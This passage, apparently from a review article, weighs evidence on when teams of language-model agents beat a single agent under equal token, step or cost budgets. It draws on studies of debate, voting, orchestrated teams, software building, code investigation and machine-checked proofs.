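The average is also a poor predictor of the next study's result. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's statistical model, if a single agent with several attempts or an equal limit answers half of the questions correctly, a team would answer about 45% correctly on average. The 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from about 37% to 53%, so that study could find a small team advantage.

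The nine studies are not a representative sample. Six are sceptical audits of teams, and most tasks involve answering questions, where one agent can read everything it needs. One person chose and coded the studies. The choice of baseline and test can also favour a method's inventors. For example, one team method led by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit.

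### Voting against debate with a small model

The debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which often ended in unanimous wrong answers, was also part of an equal-budget test. The debating copies got 56.7% of the exam questions right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A majority vote of 16 independent answers got 58.1% right, using 13,982 tokens per question.

The difference is too small to show that debate is worse, but the 95% interval rules out an advantage for debate of more than 3.5 points. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions, accuracy fell only to 55.0%, which suggests that the content of the discussion hardly mattered. Voting on the first five answers would have saved 78% of the debate's tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, although this estimate is also uncertain by several points either way.

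*Mixture-of-agents*, in which a further call combines several agents' answers, scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

In the test that split the evidence among the agents, the debating team was right 18.2% of the time and beat voting on a nearly equal budget. When agents answered without communicating, a vote of 30 answers was right only 1.0% of the time, and a vote of five was right 7.7% of the time. Adding votes lowered accuracy because most agents' evidence pointed to the wrong answer.

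But with four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Debate with irrelevant messages reached 24.8%, although it used 48% more tokens. A team can therefore win an equal-budget comparison and still be useless. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used only 777 tokens.

A budget can also leave out the search for a good team. Suppose a designer tries 20 arrangements on the same test and reports the best. In a simulation where no arrangement had a real advantage, leaving this search out of the budget led to a false win 24.6% of the time.

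### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested larger models on two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. They set limits of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens and compared a single agent with five kinds of team. The table shows average accuracy over both sets and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro):

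| Thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of workers | Debate | Independent attempts and a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the results at the smallest budget because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. Teams may have done well there partly because they could reason in their messages and answers, which don't count towards the limit on thinking tokens. At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

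The single agent stayed well ahead of the chain of workers, but debate nearly matched it at 10,000 tokens. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored higher at that budget, with 45.8% against 42.8% for the ordinary single agent.

Whether the chain counts as a team is also debatable. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies it as one long line of reasoning split into calls. Without the chain, the teams in Tran and Kiela's data go from an average of 0.7 points behind the single agent to 0.2 points ahead. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence against passing work along a chain than against teams in general.

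On the MuSiQue questions with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed only about 260 thinking tokens as a single agent and about 530 as a chain. The single agent still did better:

| Result | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Both right | 265 |
| Only the single agent right | 124 |
| Only the chain right | 72 |
| Both wrong | 714 |

The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This helped when the single agent had stopped looking too early, but at other times the chain drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain got right.

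Choosing the right system for each question would have produced 39% correct answers, compared with 33% for the single agent alone and 29% for the chain alone. Choosing between two different attempts by a single agent might produce a similar gain, so the 39% is not evidence for using a team.

Tran and Kiela expect a team to become competitive when it gets extra computation that nobody counts, or when the single agent can't make good use of its context. To test the second condition, they damaged the context in four ways, using Qwen3-30B with 1,000 thinking tokens:

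- **Replacing words with random ones.** The single agent led when 30% of the tokens were random, but the chain was clearly better at 70%.
- **Masking words.** The chain again won at 70%.
- **Deleting words.** The two were about equal at moderate levels, and the single agent regained a small lead at the highest.
- **Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic.** The single agent stayed ahead throughout, by less than with a clean context.

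These results support the theory, but documents in which 70% of the words are random are rare. Irrelevant sentences are much closer to what an agent finds in a web search, and the chain never came out ahead with those. The experiments also involved no tools and relatively little text, so they did not test material too long for one context window.

### Anthropic's research system

That case is the main argument for the research system Anthropic described in 2025, which beat a single agent by 90.2% in a comparison without equal budgets. Anthropic largely agrees with the sceptics about the cause, writing in *How we built our multi agent research system* that teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

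Anthropic supports this with an analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The analysis shows a correlation, and the team's lead was measured on a different test, so the 80% figure is not the share of that lead that came from extra tokens. The same number of tokens can also give different results with different models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

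Anthropic responds to the objection about budgets, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, by arguing that separate context windows provide capacity a single agent lacks. In one example that Willison reproduces, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among subagents and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one by one, and failed.

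Suppose such a task involves reading 60 documents of 10,000 tokens each. The total of 600,000 tokens is three times the 200,000-token window those models had, so a single agent would have to discard or summarise much of what it read. If five subagents split the documents evenly, each would read 12 and need only 120,000 tokens of context.

Dividing the reading can even save tokens. If one agent reads 15 such documents one at a time and rereads its history with every call, it processes 1.2 million tokens. If three agents read five documents each in the same way, they process 450,000 in total. Discounts for recently processed text reduce the financial saving, and the team also uses tokens for instructions and reports.

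In practice, the overhead of a team usually outweighs its benefits. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic also warns that subagents running one after another use the extra tokens of a team without gaining its speed.

Anthropic reported that research time on complex questions fell by up to 90% when the lead agent started three to five subagents at once and each subagent used at least three tools at once. The baseline was an earlier version of the team that did these things in sequence. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so the figure doesn't show how much time a team saves over a single agent.

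For very large jobs, an equal-budget comparison may take too long to run. In 2026, Anthropic had a team of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need almost two years to write as much. According to DAPLab (2026), the proof was too large for any single agent, and early attempts failed because agents lost track of their work and duplicated it until they had a shared record of which results depended on which. Those failures show that a large team needs good organisation, but not what one agent could have done with the same tokens and two years.

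### When a fixed budget is better split

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, developed a theory of when several weak agents beat one strong agent with the same total budget. In its main version, each question has two possible answers and the agents vote. A system's *bias* μ measures how far it is above chance, so that its accuracy is (1 + μ)/2. The result depends on four quantities:

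- **β** describes how quickly one agent improves. With a budget of x, its bias is roughly proportional to x^β.
- **ρ** is the correlation between agents' errors. As in the simple voting model described earlier, it is the probability that all the voters behave identically.
- **γ(m)** is the reliability of a message of m tokens. If the receiver misreads a vote with probability ε, γ is 1 − 2ε. Longer messages are more reliable but use more of the budget.
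- **W** is the size of the context window. One agent can combine N messages only if N × m is no larger than W, and a bigger team has to combine its votes in several layers.

Take a budget of nine units. An agent with one unit is right 60% of the time, so its bias is 0.2. If β is 0.25, giving all nine units to one agent multiplies its bias by 9^0.25, or 1.73, and raises its accuracy to 67.3%. The alternative is a vote of nine agents with one unit each. Adding one difficulty at a time, and ignoring the cost of reading the votes, gives:

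| Nine agents | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Independent errors, perfect messages | 73.3% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.3 | 69.3% |
| In addition, 10% of votes misread | 66.3% |
| In addition, only three votes fit into a context window | 62.4% |

In the last row, three groups of three vote first, and their results go to a final vote. The team starts 6 points ahead of the single agent and ends almost 5 points behind. If β were 0.5, the single agent would reach 80% and beat even the team with no difficulties.

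Liu and colleagues summarise how well a layered team combines votes in an exponent, s. Before the team's accuracy levels off, combining N agents multiplies their bias by about N^s. But each agent receives only B/N of a total budget B, so the team's bias grows in proportion to

(B/N)^β × N^s = B^β × N^(s − β)

Splitting the budget among more agents therefore helps only when s is greater than β. If errors are independent and messages are perfect, each majority vote of three multiplies a small bias by 1.5, so s is 0.37. If the receiver misreads 10% of votes, the factor falls to 1.2 and s to 0.17. When β is 0.25, the team outperforms a single agent in the first case but does worse in the second.

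The "phase transition" in the title occurs when the factor falls below 1. With groups of three and independent errors, this happens once the receiver misreads more than one vote in six. Each layer then reduces the team's advantage over chance, and a deep enough team does no better than flipping a coin, however many agents it has.

Liu and colleagues checked these boundaries in simulations built on the theory's assumptions. Real teams do more than vote on yes-or-no questions, and a designer would have to measure β, ρ and γ for a given model and task before using the rule.

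Tran and Kiela's results at least point in the expected direction. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens improved the single agent by only 0.8 points, which suggests a β close to zero in that range. Independent attempts with a judge gained 8.7 points and almost matched the single agent. The theory would explain why they didn't improve further if the attempts shared many of their errors.

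## Which tasks reward a team

Most of the equal-budget comparisons above used questions that an agent can answer by reading and thinking. Many agents now do longer jobs with tools, such as repairing software or searching company filings, and some of these jobs are much easier to divide than others.

### Six kinds of work

Kim and colleagues tested their five arrangements (one agent, independent agents, peers, an orchestrator with workers, and a hybrid) on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. This made 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark. They kept the prompts and tools the same so that only the model and the arrangement varied.

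The table shows the average share of tasks that each arrangement completed. A few figures are calculated from the relative changes or the results for individual models that the paper reports.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% | – |
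| Office work | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Jobs on the command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 27.8% | 29.4% |

In financial analysis, the orchestrated team did 80.8% better than the single agent. In crafting, every team did 39% to 70% worse. The differences were much smaller in the other four tasks, except that the independent agents did poorly in web research. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

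### A wall and a merger

Individual runs help explain the two extremes. A single agent needed three steps to craft a diorite wall: looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent had a useful job, because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. The team spent its effort on messages about work that hardly needed doing.

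The finance example was a question about a merger. The single agent ran a web search, looked briefly at the company's official filings, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. In the team, one agent read news about regulation, another searched the filings and a third examined the effect on operations, without having to wait for each other's results. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

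Amdahl's law predicts that extra agents speed up a task only to the extent that its parts can be done in parallel. A similar difference between tasks appears in the quality of the work. An agent with a limited number of steps covers less of a broad question, so helpers can find things it would have missed. They find nothing new when the task is a fixed series of steps, such as a recipe.

Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1. Finance scored 0.407 and crafting 0.419, so complexity does not explain why teams did so well at finance and so badly at crafting. The score is also a doubtful predictor because it partly reflects how much teams struggled with each benchmark.

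### How much of the finance gain came from coordination

The independent agents in this study never communicated, and a final step only joined their outputs, yet they raised the finance score from 34.9% to about 55%. They gained about 20 percentage points, compared with 28 for the orchestrated team, which suggests that most of that team's improvement came from doing more research rather than from coordinating it. Joining outputs may also help in this test because answers are graded against a list of expected points, and three answers are likely to cover more of them than one.

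The same method of joining outputs makes the independent agents a poor proxy for majority voting. The final step did not compare the answers or choose between them, so one agent's mistake could end up in the result. The agents' low scores in web research and crafting are therefore weak evidence of how well a vote would have done.

The budgets matter here too. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of steps and the number of tokens. However, the settings in their appendix allow a single agent 10 steps, three debating peers 27 and the three workers under an orchestrator 45. The averages also fit unequal budgets better:

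| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate | Successes per 1,000 tokens (relative scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 67.7 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 42.4 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 23.9 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 21.5 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 13.6 |

The hybrid team cannot have averaged 44 turns if the total limit was 10. It succeeded about as often as the single agent but had a fifth as many successes per token, so it must have used roughly five times as many tokens.

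If the single agents really had fewer steps, the finance result shows only what a team can do with extra resources. The crafting result is then stronger evidence against teams, because they lost despite having more steps. The limit of three steps per worker per round may have hurt them, though, since the diorite wall requires all three.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

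The number comes from a statistical model in which the effect of having more agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

This threshold is imprecise. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second number is also uncertain, because the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark tend to be alike. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this similarity, the second number's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not statistically significant.

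They nevertheless call the effect their most robust finding, although a different result is the one that clearly survives the correction. A single agent's score helps predict a team's score on the same task. Teams tend to do well where single agents do well, but this doesn't show when a team stops being worthwhile. Arrangements in which errors spread more easily did worse when the single agent was strong. This result also survives the correction, and it supports the rule indirectly.

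On software repair and command-line tasks, the rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The individual results give the same figure if teams count as helpful whenever the best of the four beats the single agent. Each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the best of four teams will often beat the single agent's score by luck.

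The rule makes 13 correct predictions out of 16 when the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams. It is right in all seven cases where the single agent scored at least 45%, but in only six of the nine where it scored less, so it seems more useful for ruling teams out than for recommending them. The six task averages show the same pattern. On the three tasks where the single agent scored above 45%, only one of the twelve team results beat the single agent's, while the tasks below 45% included a large gain, a small one and several losses.

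In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of the study, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The evidence better supports this more modest description.

### Seventeen times the errors?

The study found that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These are *trace-level* estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the records of each run. They do not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

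The *task-level* figure compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the success rates in the table above, independent agents fail on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For the other teams, the ratio is about 1. So an orchestrator's checks may prevent a lot of wasted work, but they hardly change the share of tasks that fail.

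Checking reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases in orchestrated teams, compared with 12% to 19% for single agents. But teams also introduced failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments. These affected 1.8% of cases in orchestrated teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated rules.

### Predicting the best arrangement

The full statistical model has 20 parameters, covering overhead, messages, errors and other measurements. It explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A version that uses only the general ability of the agents' model, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The coordination measurements add very little, which isn't surprising because each of the five arrangements has a single value for overhead and another for error amplification, whatever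 the task. The statistical model can therefore hardly separate the effect of overhead from anything else that differs between the arrangements.

The predictor still picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. It did worse when Kim and colleagues applied it to web research with newer models. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but another team did better in each case.

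With those three models, the best team still beat the single agent, by 48% to 45% for GPT-5.2, 50% to 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. These models have since been superseded too. If the 45% rule holds, fewer tasks should benefit from a team as single agents improve, although people will also give agents harder tasks.

Kim and colleagues' suggestion that teams suffer most when a task involves many tools has weaker support. This result also loses its statistical significance once they account for having only six benchmarks. On average, teams of peers did better than a single agent at office work, which had 16 tools, while orchestrated teams did much worse than a single agent at command-line jobs, which had two.

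### Fifty web applications

In October 2026, Vals AI tested teams on a larger job with much newer models. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 complete web applications from written specifications, and other agents then clicked through the applications to see whether they worked. A lead agent could have up to five subagents at a time. It was instructed to divide the work into independent parts, delegate them, and then combine and check the result.

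Building an application seems well suited to a team, because different agents can build its database, interface and other parts. Each model ran at two levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting.

| Model and effort | Score, one agent → team | Cost per application | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12 → 12 min |
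| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38 → 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20 → 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 75 → 174 min |

Only the gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. The single agent in that comparison already scored 77.6%, far above the supposed threshold of 45%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Vals AI measures the share of tests that an application passes and gives credit for unfinished applications. Still, a team can be useful even when a single agent already performs well.

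Sol's users could also spend the extra money on more reasoning. Moving from medium to maximum effort raised the single agent's score by 11.4 points for an extra $3.60 per application. The medium-effort team gained 7.3 points for an extra $1.85. The team therefore improved slightly more per dollar and finished three times as fast as the maximum-effort agent, but its score was lower. Users could also change the model. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while Sol's best team scored slightly less and cost over twice as much.

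Sol's lead usually divided the application within minutes, let the subagents work in parallel and tested the result itself. Opus's lead first wrote down how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Its teams took longer than one agent because each wave had to wait for the previous one.

Most of the extra cost came from rereading. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million tokens of previously processed text per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Each subagent had to reread its own copy of the specification and its own history.

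Vals AI ran each setup only once and tested one kind of software, so small differences between these scores mean little. Still, the results show that a team isn't always faster or better than a single agent, even when the job has obvious parts.

### Listening while working

Dividing a job is harder when one agent's discoveries change what another should do. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. In July 2026, a team that passed messages in a different way did much better than a single agent on a task of this kind.

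*AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 124 questions about 11 large software projects. To answer each question, an agent has to build and run the software and follow what happens across many files. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every fact on a checklist.

In most teams, an agent either has to stop working to listen for messages or hears from its teammates only when a phase of the work ends. AgentRadio gives each agent a small background program that watches for messages mentioning that agent. The agent sees a message after finishing its current step, and sending one doesn't interrupt its work either. Because the watcher is an ordinary program, communication uses tokens only when an agent sends or reads a message, not while it waits.

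Four agents then follow a fixed procedure:

1. Each agent explores the project alone and notes which smaller questions it would need to answer.
2. The agents share what they found and negotiate who will answer what, until all of them approve.
3. Each agent works on its part and immediately reports any discovery that affects a teammate or contradicts the plan.
4. The agents review each other's findings and reopen parts that are wrong or poorly supported.
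5. One agent writes the final answer and submits it after everyone has approved.

One question required records of individual requests to MinIO, a storage program that doesn't show them by default. When agents had to stop working to listen, one agent tried to turn the records on, used the wrong setting and gave up without telling anyone. Another found the right setting but never suggested it. The team agreed that the records did not exist. When agents could listen while they worked, one turned the records on for the whole team and shared them, and the team's answer contained all 16 facts instead of 11.

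Background listening can't help when no agent makes the discovery. In a question about Grafana, a program for displaying data, four of the nine facts depended on a conclusion that no agent in either team reached, so both teams missed all four.

Ren and colleagues added one ingredient at a time, with two models:

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per question | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cost per question |
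| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 | 29.0% | $0.42 |
| Best of six single-agent runs | 37.9% | $17.76 | 31.4% | $2.52 |
| Four agents that divide the work | 39.5% | $5.38 | 31.4% | $0.77 |
| With negotiation and review | 51.6% | $15.59 | 39.5% | $1.93 |
| With background listening | 62.1% | $19.45 | 50.8% | $2.46 |

The full team cost about as much as six single-agent runs and scored 24 points higher than the best of them. Ren and colleagues ran the single agent on all 124 questions six times and kept the run with the highest total, without combining the six answers to each question. A single call that read all six answers and collected their facts would be a stronger baseline, particularly because an answer fails if it lacks even one fact. The result shows that the team beat simple repetition, but it doesn't show whether the team would beat the best use of the same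 $18.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes the improvement look larger. The single Opus agent supplied 84.2% of the required facts and the full team supplied 93.1%, a gain of about 9 points, but the share of complete answers rose by 30 points.

The evidence for the effect of background listening is stronger, because the last two rows differ only in how agents receive messages and when they share discoveries. With Opus, listening in the background turned 15 failures into successes and two successes into failures. This raised the success rate by 10.5 points and the cost by a quarter. The team setups and the single agent ranked in the same order in three repeated runs on 30 of the questions.

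The effect of dividing the work also depended on the type of question. Dividing it without negotiation raised the number of correct answers about the causes of faults from 9 to 16, probably because agents could investigate different suspected causes separately. For questions about how a whole system fits together, it lowered the number from 15 to 13, but the number rose to 24 with negotiation and 30 with background listening. A task with connected parts can therefore suit a team, but only if the agents can revise the division as they learn more.

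Switching to a newer model gave much of the same improvement without a team. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57.2%, 5 points below four agents running Opus 4.6.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Independent attempts are unusually effective on tasks with a reliable test of success. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to test whether each attempt had succeeded.

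The *sequential agent* writes a program and a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. Several copies can work separately, and the system needs only one to succeed. Unlike a majority vote, this works even if 15 of 16 attempts fail.

One team of agents divides up a proof about a program. Software extracts each statement that still needs proving and gives it to a separate agent. If an agent finds that its statement can't be proved, it asks for a change to the program. The team then keeps the proofs that still apply and works on the rest.

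| Model | Sequential agents | Team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The sequential agents had 16 attempts of up to 32 turns each, or at most 512 turns per problem. The team could use up to 128 agents with 8 turns each, or at most 1,024 turns. The team lost with three of the four models despite having twice the maximum number of turns, although turns can differ in length.

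Gloeckle and colleagues found sequential agents especially efficient at small budgets, so a team would have to overtake them as the budget grows. Within the budgets in the table, the team did so only with Gemini 3 Pro. The budget at which a team overtakes sequential agents depends on the model as well as the task. On harder programs, such as sorting algorithms, the team kept making progress over hundreds of calls, but Gloeckle and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

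### Small agents against a large model

A team might also be worthwhile if it lets cheap models do the work of an expensive one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tested teams of an orchestrator and a few small specialists, with restricted communication between the agents. On tasks like those in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, these teams consistently outperformed much larger single models.

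This comparison changes both the size of the models and the number of agents. To measure what the team contributes, researchers also need to test a single *small* agent with the same tools. If that agent does as well as the team, the result comes from the tools rather than the division of work. *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) separates some of these factors by varying model size, tools and reasoning independently, using Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

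*Rethinking Scale* (2026) compared small models working alone, as a single agent with tools, and in a team that passes each request to a suitable specialist. The single agent with tools had the best balance of performance and cost, while the team added overhead for limited gains.

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* reports that small agents match larger ones on simple tasks but fall behind as search and programming tasks become more complex. In the paper's method, agents bid for each task with a plan, so that a larger model takes over when a small one is unlikely to succeed. This requires a good way of choosing an agent, but not necessarily a team that works on the task together.

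### Ten thousand agents and one proof

At the other extreme, some searches are too large for a single agent to finish in a reasonable time. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a flowing liquid or gas can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that the equations can break down in this way for a fluid that starts at rest and experiences a smooth external force.

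OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI started groups of agents on several famous problems. Agents could communicate within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others looked for a breakdown.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.
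3. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also switched to a further trained version of the model during the work.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. One group of about 10,000 agents, guided in this way, found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

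The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. They sent one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent most of their effort on the problem rather than on writing to each other. This ratio doesn't account for how many agents read each message, and OpenAI does not explain how the agents divided the problem or whether any led the others.

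OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

The result shows that a very large group of agents can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years, but it doesn't show that the agents succeeded because they cooperated. OpenAI used a new and stronger model and gave the agents a closely related result, and its staff moved promising ideas between groups. Thousands of agents also make thousands of attempts, and one of them might have succeeded without any messages.

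A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. But OpenAI could have compared the group against 10,000 agents working separately, or against a group of 100. Lean would make the comparison easy to score, because it accepts a valid proof regardless of who wrote it. Without such a test, nobody knows how many agents were necessary or how much their messages helped.

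The closest human comparison can't fill this gap. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on related problems for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex. But they solved a different version of the Euler problem, with other models and far fewer resources. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, although OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released.

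### Matching the task to the team

The table combines these results with the evidence from earlier sections. "One agent" includes an agent that makes several separate attempts.

| Property of the task | Likely winner | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several lines of research can proceed separately | Team with an orchestrator | Moderate. Finance scores rose by 80.8% in the study by Kim and colleagues, but the teams probably had more steps, and agents that never communicated achieved most of the gain |
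| Each step depends on the one before | One agent | Strong. Teams did 39% to 70% worse at crafting, and Mieczkowski and colleagues found almost no gain in speed on highly serial programming tasks |
| One agent already does well | Usually one agent | Moderate. Teams rarely helped above 45% in the study by Kim and colleagues, but Vals AI found a clear gain from 77.6% |
| All the evidence fits comfortably in one context window | One agent | Strong for answering questions, from the equal-budget tests by Tran and Kiela and by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |
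| The material overflows the context window | Team, or one agent that clears its context | Moderate. Fresh contexts helped in the ledger test by Anchan and Sen, and managing a single agent's context removed most of Kimi's lead on BrowseComp |
| Discoveries in one part change the work in another | Team whose agents can share findings as they work | Moderate. Ren and colleagues found large gains, but against a weak way of using six single-agent runs |
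| A computer can check the result | One agent with many attempts, at least for small budgets | Moderate. In the tests by Gloeckle and colleagues, the team won with only one of four models |
| The result matters less than finishing quickly | Team, if its parts really run in parallel | Mixed. Sol's teams saved time and Opus's teams lost it in the test by Vals AI |
| A simple task has to be cheap | One small agent with tools | Limited. *Rethinking Scale* favours a single agent, while the ICLR paper found that small teams can beat large models |
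| There are very many ideas to try and a large budget | Many agents | Strong that it can work, from OpenAI, but weak on whether the agents need to cooperate |
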